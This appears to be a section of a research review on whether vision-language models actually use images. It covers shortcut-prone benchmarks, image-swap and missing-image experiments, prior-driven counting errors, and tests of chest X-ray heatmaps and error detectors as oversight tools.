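The RefCOCO tests are close to solved, partly because a model can often find the object without using the whole phrase. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B on RefCOCO with altered phrases. The model boxed the intended object in 92.7% of cases with the real phrases, 82.8% with their words in random order, and 35.1% with every phrase replaced by "the one", which identifies nothing. It may have found objects without a useful phrase because people tend to describe prominent objects, or because it had trained on the same photographs.

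Dong and colleagues built Ref-Adv to remove these shortcuts. Each photograph has at least three objects of the same kind, and at least one of the wrong ones fits part of the phrase. The words "the one" were enough to find the right object in only 21.4% of cases, and scrambling the words of the phrase lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 41.5%. But deleting one descriptive detail from each phrase lowered accuracy only from 58.3% to 51.9%. If every detail were needed, at least two objects would fit the shortened phrase, and accuracy should fall by about half. Many phrases therefore still seem to contain more detail than a model needs.

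A box doesn't show that the object exists, either. The gRefCOCO dataset includes phrases that match nothing in the picture. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B handled 27.2% of these phrases correctly in one test set and 14.8% in another, although its accuracy on single objects was 90.4% and 83.3%. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these phrases to 89.4% and 83.8% but lowered single-object accuracy to 73.9% and 75.1%.

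### Why a correct box need not be the evidence

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there a dog?" and then draws a box around the dog. The box can't have contributed to the answer, because it came afterwards. The model may have said "yes" because of a water bowl in the image and located the dog only when asked for a box. As described earlier, the attention heads that matter for locating an object are partly different from those that matter for naming it. In its agreement test, *AnswerMap* found that a model's points usually matched a map built from its answers about strips of the image. This shows that the model locates objects consistently, but it doesn't show what an earlier answer depended on.

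A model that draws the box first can use it in its answer, but doesn't have to. Some evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' benchmark, which breaks a complicated request into ordered steps, each with its own boxes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the last step right in 41.5% of requests but every step right in only 12.7%. Some steps are independent of each other, so a mistake in one need not affect the next. In requests where later steps refer back to earlier regions, as in "the man in the hat" followed by "the bag beside him", it got the last step right in 37.8% and every step right in 24.0%. More than a third of the correct final answers in these requests therefore followed at least one wrong box. Some of those boxes may have been only slightly off, since the scoring is strict, and the last region may sometimes have been identifiable without the earlier ones, for example if the image showed only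 one bag. Either way, the model could reach the right region without correctly marking the regions that were supposed to lead there.

Hiding the boxed region and repeating the original question would test whether the answer relied on it.

### Checking written reasoning against the picture

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often describes the picture. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning with spot-the-difference puzzles, which are hard to solve from general knowledge. They edited photographs so that one to five things changed colour, moved or disappeared, and had people check the results. The benchmark has 3,000 pairs of pictures.

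For pairs with one difference, 12 models were asked whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. GPT-4o did so in 5.0% of easy cases and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16.5% and 37.5%. Lv and colleagues conclude that models fall back on language priors or guess when a difference is hard to see. Several open models showed the opposite trend. MiniCPM-V-2.6's rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 10.9% on hard ones, but this probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. On pairs with several differences, it detected that something had changed only 31.2% of the time, and a model that always judges two pictures to be the same never contradicts itself because it answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

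GLM-4.5V detected a change in 92.5% of the image pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3% on how well its reasoning matched the real differences. Lv and colleagues call the second score faithfulness, though it compares the reasoning text with the images, not with what caused the model's answer. A model could base its answer on a real difference and describe it wrongly, or describe a difference correctly but base its answer on something else.

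To find out where the errors arise, Lv and colleagues compared attention maps with the token activation maps described earlier. Sometimes the model barely attended to the changed region, a failure they call perceptual blindness. At other times it attended to the right region but described it wrongly, for example by giving the wrong attribute. They interpret this as the model making up a plausible explanation that overrides the visual evidence, but it could also be a simple misreading, as in the earlier receipt example.

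Another approach checks a model's reasoning one claim at a time. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* did this for questions about videos, navigation and multi-step tasks. Software extracted each claim, such as "there is a red chair", and an object detector checked the relevant frames for the chair. Each step's score was the fraction of its claims that the detector confirmed, so two out of three gave 0.67. The average over all steps is the model's step grounding rate.

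This rate correlated at 0.83 with how well models kept their accuracy on unfamiliar material. The 24 data points come from only eight models, each tested on three benchmarks, and none of the models is newer than 2024. On all three benchmarks, the models rank in the same order by accuracy as by grounding, although the paper argues that grounding is a separate ability. The correlation may therefore mean only that stronger models do better on every measure. On the multi-step tasks, six of the eight models had a higher grounding rate than accuracy, so the gap between accuracy and grounding mentioned at the start of the report isn't universal.

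### Swapping the picture before the model "checks" it

Models that reason at length often write something like "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they do:

1. The model receives a picture and a question, and writes its reasoning.
2. The researchers replace the picture with one that looks almost the same but has a different correct answer.
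3. They add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue.

If the model uses the picture again, it should reach the new answer. Shi and colleagues made 800 pairs from mathematics and college-level questions and tested 15 open models, since closed models don't allow this kind of swap. In another version, the user sent a new message asking the model to look again. The accuracies below are percentages for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Thinking" versions are trained to write long reasoning.

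| Model | No swap | Swap, model's own "check" | Swap, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The new pictures weren't much harder, since every model's accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when it was given no earlier reasoning. The wording of the added sentence made little difference, and the largest thinking model did no better when the researchers swapped the picture at a point where it had written such a sentence itself. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the original reasoning, which suggests the model was following its own text.

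Shi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy after the model's own sentence to that sentence not raising attention to the image enough. Attention rose more after the user's request, but it started from a lower level. In the four layers they report for the 235B Thinking model, it ended only 1% to 29% higher than after the model's own sentence. That difference is small compared with the gap in accuracy, which was 85.4% after the user's request and 34.1% after the model's own sentence. Attention does play some part, because doubling the attention weights on image tokens raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. But the amount of attention alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

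So "let me check" is poor evidence that a model has checked anything. Its original reasoning may still have used the picture. Pictures don't normally change halfway through an answer, so a model that has already written down the angles of a triangle can solve the problem from what it wrote, which may well have come from the right pixels.

### Describing images that aren't there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without attaching any image. The test, called Phantom-0, covers 20 categories, including X-rays, birds and floor plans. GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

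The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models in late 2025. With no image supplied, they confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The companies' own chat interfaces noticed missing images more often, but falsely telling them that there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

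Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Overall, the model named diseases more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, and its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so the results don't show how often the model would diagnose a disease when a user forgets to attach one. The test is closer to an upload failing without the software detecting it.

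These descriptions look like descriptions of real images, so anyone checking grounding can't conclude from a detailed, fluent description alone that the model used the image.

### Benchmark scores without images

The same paper then ran four frontier models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The prompts stayed the same and didn't mention that anything was missing. Asadi and colleagues summarise the results as a mirage score:

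$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times100\%$$

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

This score makes the models look more independent of the image than they are, because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects with four options per question, GPT-5.1 got 76.0% right with images and 47.9% without, which gives a mirage score of 63%. Random guessing would get 25%. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 51.0 points with images and 22.9 without, so the text alone accounts for about 45% of the model's above-chance score.

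GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, using hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The warning also asked the model to give reasons, which may have affected its answers, and they tested only one model this way. Whatever the cause, researchers who ask a model to guess to find questions that don't need an image will probably miss some.

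ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the set with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It couldn't have used an X-ray, so the questions and answer options must contain strong clues. But it learned those clues from 100,000 examples, so its success doesn't show that the frontier models used the same clues or ignored the X-rays.

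### Weak benchmarks or blind models?

One reply to *Mirage* is that it reveals weak benchmarks more than models that ignore images. If the text of a question gives away the answer, a model can answer without the image even if it uses the image when given one. In Ky and colleagues' tennis racket example, described earlier, either the question or the picture was enough. *Mirage Probes* tried to separate the two possibilities by reading hidden states.

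The paper's own filter for benchmarks, B-Clean, provides better evidence. It runs every model being compared without images and removes each question that any of them answers correctly. The models then take the remaining questions with the images restored. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models, whose accuracies before and after filtering were, in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
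|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

The filter removes about three quarters of each benchmark, but not all of those questions are necessarily flawed. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, and the filter would remove those.

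Every model had answered the remaining MMMU-Pro questions wrongly without the image, but with it, between 67% and 73% of answers were right. Random variation between runs can't account for such a large change, so the images must have supplied much of what the models needed. This supports the reply about weak benchmarks, but the microscopy results don't. Guessing among MicroVQA's five options would score 20%, and the models did no better than that or only slightly better. Some of the remaining questions may be too hard or have wrong answer keys, but there is little sign on these questions that the models got anything useful from the microscope images.

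Lan and colleagues found that accuracy on POPE fell to 50%, which is chance, when models had no image. This is compatible with the paper's results because POPE's balanced yes-or-no questions contain almost no clue to the answer, whereas a medical question may include the patient's history and a list of diagnoses, some much more likely than others. The mirage score can also be misleading. On POPE, a model that scores 90% with images and 50% without would have a mirage score of 56%, even though all of its success above chance depends on the images.

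### Pictures that contradict what models know

Pictures of unusual things make it easier to tell whether a model is seeing or guessing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gives the example of a peacock. A model can say how many legs the bird has by counting them, or by recognising it and recalling that peacocks have two. Both methods work for an ordinary peacock, but only counting gives the right answer for a picture of one with three legs.

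For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags, chessboards, game grids, optical illusions and patterned grids. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what would normally be true. Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

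The perfect scores on ordinary pictures were therefore not evidence that the models counted the legs. The models had to recognise a puma in the picture to answer "four", so they grounded the animal, but they did not ground the number of legs.

Vo and colleagues report that linear probes on the encoders of vision-language models identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so an image encoder can register the extra leg. The five leading models are closed, so the probes can't show whether their encoders registered it too. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of expected answers to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background triggers the expected answer. But they changed the picture substantially for some subjects, and isolating an object can also make its parts easier to count.

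Telling the models to double-check their answers or rely only on the image helped very little, whereas a similar request restored most of the lost accuracy in Shi and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the models in that experiment were repeating a mistake from their own earlier text, which a new message can interrupt, while the assumption that pumas have four legs comes from training. Vo and colleagues also found that showing the models examples of altered pictures didn't help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* argues that such examples can help.

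Tools for cropping and zooming are another possible remedy, but they raised o4-mini's counting accuracy by only 1.9 points, partly because the model used them on fewer than a third of the questions. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) tested tools on pairs of original and altered pictures, with questions on subjects including counting, clothing and medical scans. The tools helped in some settings, but models could still give the expected answer after a tool had shown them evidence against it.

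Scores on newer models are harder to compare. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly on their pictures. *Seeing is Believing* (October 2026) used scenes that are rare but real, with multiple-choice questions whose right answer goes against common sense. The small open models LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3.5-8B scored 25.4% and 44.6%, and a method designed to reduce the influence of priors raised the second score to 51.9%. On DO-Bench's unexpected and missing objects, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right about 85% of the time. It may therefore be easier for a model to notice an out-of-place object, such as a saxophone in a kitchen, than a changed detail, such as a fifth leg on a puma.

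These failures are compatible with the experiments with blue strawberries, from which Lietzow and colleagues concluded that models rely on the picture by default. The researchers analysed only the pictures for which a model had already named the visible colour correctly, which excludes the cases in which prior knowledge overrides vision.

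## Chest X-rays: several checks run on the same models

Researchers can compare different checks on the same chest X-rays because radiologists have marked the signs of disease on thousands of them. Grounding matters in this field because a missed sign can harm a patient and medical systems increasingly show users a heatmap as an explanation. Accuracy is a poor guide to grounding, since a text-only model topped one chest X-ray test, as described earlier.

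### Three tests of one heatmap

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful heatmap. The model has to use the image, and the heatmap has to be brightest where hiding that part of the image changes the answer. The researchers tested Google's medical model MedGemma-4B and two fine-tuned versions of it that answer more consistently when a question is reworded. Fine-tuning changed five layers in one version and all 34 in the other. They also tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the chest X-ray model CheXagent-2-3b, and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

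A model may fail a test only because the test can't detect grounding. The study therefore added two positive controls, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, which are ordinary image classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Their maps came from Grad-CAM.

The first test used 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset on which radiologists had drawn boxes. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the attention from the last text token over layers 10 to 20 and kept the tenth of the map with the most attention. For the original MedGemma, the radiologists' box had a coverage score of 0.037, lower than the same box after it was shifted (0.042) and two kinds of random box (0.048 and 0.052). The last token may be a poor choice for measuring attention, as Kadir and Sonntag's knockout experiments suggested, though trying other layers didn't change the pattern.

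The second test used 643 examples from CheXlocalize, where radiologists had outlined ten conditions pixel by pixel. No method put more than 22% of its heat inside the outlines for any vision-language model, and the brightest point in Qwen3-VL's heatmaps never fell inside an outline.

The third test hid each patch of a 16 × 16 grid in turn (8 × 8 for Qwen3-VL) and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. The table compares the resulting occlusion map with raw attention on PadChest. The rank correlation runs from −1 to 1.

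| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion map | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation means little because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches had almost no effect that its attention could match. The negative correlations are also weak, since even a correlation of −0.168 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ranks. Attention was therefore nearly unrelated to the occlusion effect, rather than opposed to it. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive (0.053 to 0.061).

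The radiologists' box contained a larger share of MedGemma's occlusion effect than of its attention, so the model relied on the right region more than its attention heatmap suggested.

CheXagent doesn't expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the effect of hiding the radiologists' whole box with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference in the answer margin was 0.038, with an interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with a blur. The test showed that this specialist model was grounded on VinDr-CXR but gave no clear sign of grounding on PadChest.

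The main runs used only a grey fill, although a smaller check with other fills produced no positive correlations either. Patch size is a bigger problem, because a patch is large compared with the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung but too small to hide most of an enlarged heart.

### What the positive controls establish

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the classifiers passed the same tests, so the fault lies with the vision-language models' heatmaps, not the tests. The numbers only partly support this. One of the two classifiers put 20.9% of its heat inside the outlines, slightly less than the 21.4% for the best MedGemma map. Both classifiers' maps beat shuffled maps, but the strongest MedGemma maps also did so on at least one measure for eight of the ten conditions.

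The insertion test does not separate them any better. DenseNet scored 0.690 and a random map scored 0.666, a gap of 0.024, which is also the upper limit of the effects for the vision-language models. The study does not report the correlation between heatmap and occlusion for either classifier, so the test behind its main conclusion has no positive control.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, included a positive control that has to rely on the image. It consists of simple classifiers, one per finding, that use features from the chest X-ray encoder RAD-DINO. They swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label, and separately blacked out either the region a radiologist had marked or a region of the same size elsewhere. The figures are percentages of correct answers that changed.

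| System | X-ray swapped for one with the opposite label | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The RAD-DINO classifiers clearly use the image. Their answers changed far more often after this swap than after a swap to an X-ray with the same label (17.7%). But hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of their answers, so an occlusion test alone would make this positive control look almost ungrounded.

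A system may keep its answer when the finding is covered because the rest of the X-ray contains enough evidence, or because it answers "yes" by default when the image shows nothing useful. Given random noise, the RAD-DINO classifiers answered "yes" 76.6% of the time, whereas Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen never did. Every X-ray in the occlusion test contained the finding, so a correct answer could only change from "yes" to "no". A system that defaults to "yes" will seldom change its answer, whatever that answer was originally based on.

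### Edited X-rays as a test for heatmaps

To judge a heatmap, researchers need to know which region the model relied on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, established this by editing the X-rays. They took findings that experts had boxed in three datasets, asked "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", and filtered the questions separately for each model:

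1. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image generator for chest X-rays, repainted the boxed region without the finding. They kept the question only if the answer flipped.
3. RadEdit repainted everything outside the box instead. They kept the question only if the answer stayed the same.

Across six open models, 1,880 questions survived when the models answered directly and 2,060 when they reasoned first. Most correct answers dropped out; with direct answers, the share that survived ranged from 3.5% for Gemma3-4B to 34% for MedGemma-4B, both on the ImaGenome dataset. These shares aren't rates of grounding. Every finding was present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" gets many questions right without using the image. A grounded answer can also drop out, for example if RadEdit leaves traces of the finding.

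Xiong and colleagues then turned each method's map into boxes and compared them with the experts' boxes on the remaining questions. The table gives the average overlap (intersection over union, in percent) for some of the 11 existing methods and for their own method, MedFocus.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Box written by the model | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
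| Best attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

None of the existing methods passes. Gradient-weighted attention drew boxes around nearly the whole picture, so they covered at least 99.9% of the marked area and made the method seem the best on two datasets. Its scores are therefore those of a map that marks everything, which averages about 26.3% over all the questions. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for three other methods, including occlusion, the methods' averages rose to between 25.3% and 26.4%, so none clearly beat a map that marks everything.

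MedFocus is a form of occlusion that hides named parts of the anatomy. It locates 11 regions, such as the left lung and the heart, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known regions. It then blacks out the box around each region, or around a pair such as both lungs, and adds up how much less likely each word of the original answer becomes:

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t\max\Big(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde x_c)\Big)$$

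Here $y_t$ is word $t$ of the answer, $x$ is the original X-ray and $\tilde x_c$ is the X-ray without region $c$. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the earlier words. The region with the largest $\Delta_c$ becomes the explanation.

MedFocus's lead is largest on ImaGenome, but its 11 regions come from that dataset, so its boxes should match the experts' boxes well there. On VinDr-CXR, where the marked areas are much smaller, it beat ordinary occlusion by only 1.2 points, and that occlusion hid 8 × 8 pixels at a time, which again may be too little to affect an answer. Blacking out the region MedFocus chose left the original answer with an average probability of 0.22, compared with 0.57 for blacking out a region of the same size elsewhere. Some of that gap is inevitable because MedFocus chooses the region with the largest effect.

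### Pointing at the heart and missing the nodule

Results for contrastive models are more favourable, but only on localisation. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven CLIP-style models on seven chest X-ray datasets. Models that recognised diseases better also located them better, and across the seven models one ability accounted for 92% of the variation in the other.

The relationship doesn't hold for individual findings. On ChestX-ray14, the best model, CARZero, had its brightest point in the marked region for 99.3% of enlarged hearts, 42.9% of collapsed lungs and 24.1% of nodules. Luo and colleagues note that models can classify small findings well and still point to the wrong place. A high score is also easier to get for hearts, because the heart is large and in nearly the same place on every X-ray.

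Luo and colleagues didn't test whether the models relied on the regions they pointed to, and better pointing doesn't guarantee that a model relies on those regions. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study, tuning all of MedGemma's layers raised the share of its brightest points that fell inside the outlines from 7.2% to 42.9%, but its correlation with occlusion, measured on other images, became more negative.

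### A finding in the hidden states but not in the answer

The sharpest disagreement is between a probe and the model's own answers. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models whether X-rays showed pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" for all 432 X-rays that showed it. They often described the signs of a collapsed lung in detail and then denied them. Lingshu-7B, a medical model fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, detected 67%.

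The two failing models also missed all 432 pneumothorax cases in a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, in which radiologists had outlined each one. Yet linear probes on the models' hidden states separated that dataset's X-rays with and without pneumothorax, with AUROCs of 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding but suppress it at the output.

The probes may have detected chest drains rather than pneumothorax, since many patients with a pneumothorax have one of these tubes to remove the air. When Kale and Bajwa excluded positive X-rays with a visible drain from their first dataset, the same probes fell to 0.421 and 0.411, below chance, although only 92 positive cases remained. They treat SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because its outlines confirm that the pneumothorax is there, but an outlined X-ray can also show a drain. Editing out the drains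 and running the probes again would help to settle which of the two they detect.

### What may be special to radiographs

The checks agree most about models that ignore the image. LLaVA-Med, for example, changed none of its correct answers under either the swap or occlusion. The checks disagree more about models that use the image. MedGemma-4B put more attention on random boxes than on the radiologists' boxes, but Xiong and colleagues' edits show that about a third of its correct answers on ImaGenome depended on the marked region.

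Poor grounding may come partly from the images. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared attention on medical images and on COCO photographs in eight medical models. Its main measure divides the attention inside an expert's box by what the box would get if attention were spread evenly. A box that covers 10% of the picture and gets 20% of the attention scores 2. In most layers, attention matched the boxes less well on medical images than on photographs. The same was true of LLaVA-1.5, a general model, so medical training doesn't explain the gap.

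The comparison isn't entirely fair, since many generative models have trained on data derived from COCO. Liu and colleagues' medical images also include CT, MRI and other scans, and they measured only attention. When they blocked HuatuoGPT-Vision's attention to the less attended parts of the image, its accuracy on X-ray questions rose from 74.2% to 80.2%, which they take as evidence that poor grounding had lowered its accuracy. But on four other medical benchmarks, the average gain was almost the same whether they blocked 30% or 90% of the image, so the exact region may matter little.

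The marked region is also a less reliable standard in radiographs than in photographs. A box around a dog in a photograph contains nearly all the evidence that it is a dog. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so some of the evidence lies outside the heart. A model that made the same comparison could fail a test based on a box around the heart, even though it had used the right evidence.

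## How far the checks can serve as oversight

Someone responsible for a vision-language model may want to test it before release, flag doubtful answers while it is in use, or find out why it failed. A check that works for one of these purposes may not work for another. For example, after a wrong diagnosis, a heatmap can suggest which part of an X-ray to investigate but may still be too unreliable to warn a doctor about the next wrong diagnosis.

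### What each use requires

Before release, a check has to be right on average. Testers have labelled images and plenty of time, so they can replace the dogs in thousands of images with other animals and count how often the model's answer changes. A check's random mistakes tend to even out over many images, but consistent ones can favour the wrong model, as POPE's faulty labels did. The test images also have to resemble the ones people will give the model.

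To flag a deployed model's answers, a check has to be right about individual answers, usually within seconds and without knowing the correct answer. It also needs a threshold set in advance.

After a failure, investigators already know the answer was wrong and want to know why. They can test the model on hundreds of edited versions of one picture, but they need the original image, the full prompt and the same version of the model. The provider of a closed model may have replaced that version by then.

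| Check | Access needed | Before release | In use | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of errors | Text only | Compares error rates | Not applicable | Shows whether the error is common |
| Attention and gradient maps | Weights | Suggest what to test | Weak as a warning | Suggest regions to edit |
| Probes of hidden states | Weights | Find information the model fails to use | Fast, but need testing on the same kind of image | Show whether the information was there |
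| Occlusion, *AnswerMap* | Output probabilities | Measure reliance | Need many runs per answer | Find regions the answer depends on |
| Replacing an object and asking again | Text only | Measures reliance | Usually too slow | Tests one suspected region |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | Measures consistency | Needs several runs | Gives no cause |
| Separate object detector | Text only | Finds invented objects | Fast | Shows whether the object was there |
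| The model's own box or explanation | Text only | Measures localisation | Gives the user something to check | Offers a lead, not a cause |

A separate detector suits closed models because it needs only the image and the answer. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses one but warns that background textures and objects that often appear together can mislead detectors too.

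### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a hallucination, and a detector flags 90% of those answers and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 contain a hallucination and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 sound answers, so only 180 of its 1,160 flags, or 15.5%, are right. If $p$ is the error rate, $d$ the share of errors the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

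$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

The same detector gives very different results at other error rates:

| Answers with a hallucination | Answers flagged | Flags that are right | Errors missed per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.4% | 4.3% | 5 |
| 2% | 11.6% | 15.5% | 20 |
| 10% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 100 |
| 30% | 34.0% | 79.4% | 300 |

As a model improves, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. At an error rate of 2%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% for half the flags to mark real errors.

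The detector can still be useful when only 15.5% of the answers it flags are errors, because reviewing 1,160 answers to find 180 errors is much less work than reviewing all 10,000. But a system that automatically rejected every flagged answer would discard more than five sound answers for each bad one. Checking a caption object by object makes a false alarm more likely. If a caption correctly names ten objects and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the detector flags at least one of them 65% of the time.

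Wrong flags may also mislead the people who see them. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) reports a small experiment with text answers in which researchers reversed half of the highlighted judgements. Accuracy tended to be lower with these wrong highlights, but the paper presents this as preliminary evidence.

### When the images change

A detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate apply only to the kind of image used to measure them. Suppose that on a new kind of image the detector catches only 60% of errors and flags 30% of sound answers. If the model's error rate stays at 2%, only 3.9% of the flags are right. But the model will probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. If its error rate rises to 10%, the share of flags that are right is 18.2%, slightly higher than on the original kind of image, but the detector misses 400 errors per 10,000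 answers instead of 20. Someone who reviews only flagged answers would not notice the extra missed errors, so reviewers also need to check a sample of the unflagged answers.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied a change of this kind in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using ordinary image classifiers instead of vision-language models. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

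The classifiers still ranked X-rays well at the new hospitals, but their thresholds often failed. At Stanford, one classifier caught only 0.8% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42.4% at the original hospital, even though its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82. A hidden-state probe with a high AUROC could fail in the same way.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps could reveal the classifiers' errors. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest and added this score to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence. With the detector calibrated at the original hospital, the results ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUROC at any site. For one classifier, adding the score made the detector worse in Hanoi. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so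 the relationship the detector had learned was wrong for Hanoi.

The score is crude, however. A map that highlights the healthy lung scores as high as one that highlights the tumour in the other lung. A measure based on where each finding usually appears might work better.

### What people do with heatmaps and boxes

Even an accurate map helps only if people use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people who had no medical training. Each judged 12 photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, with and without AI advice, which was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four forms of advice. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed:

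| Shown with the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

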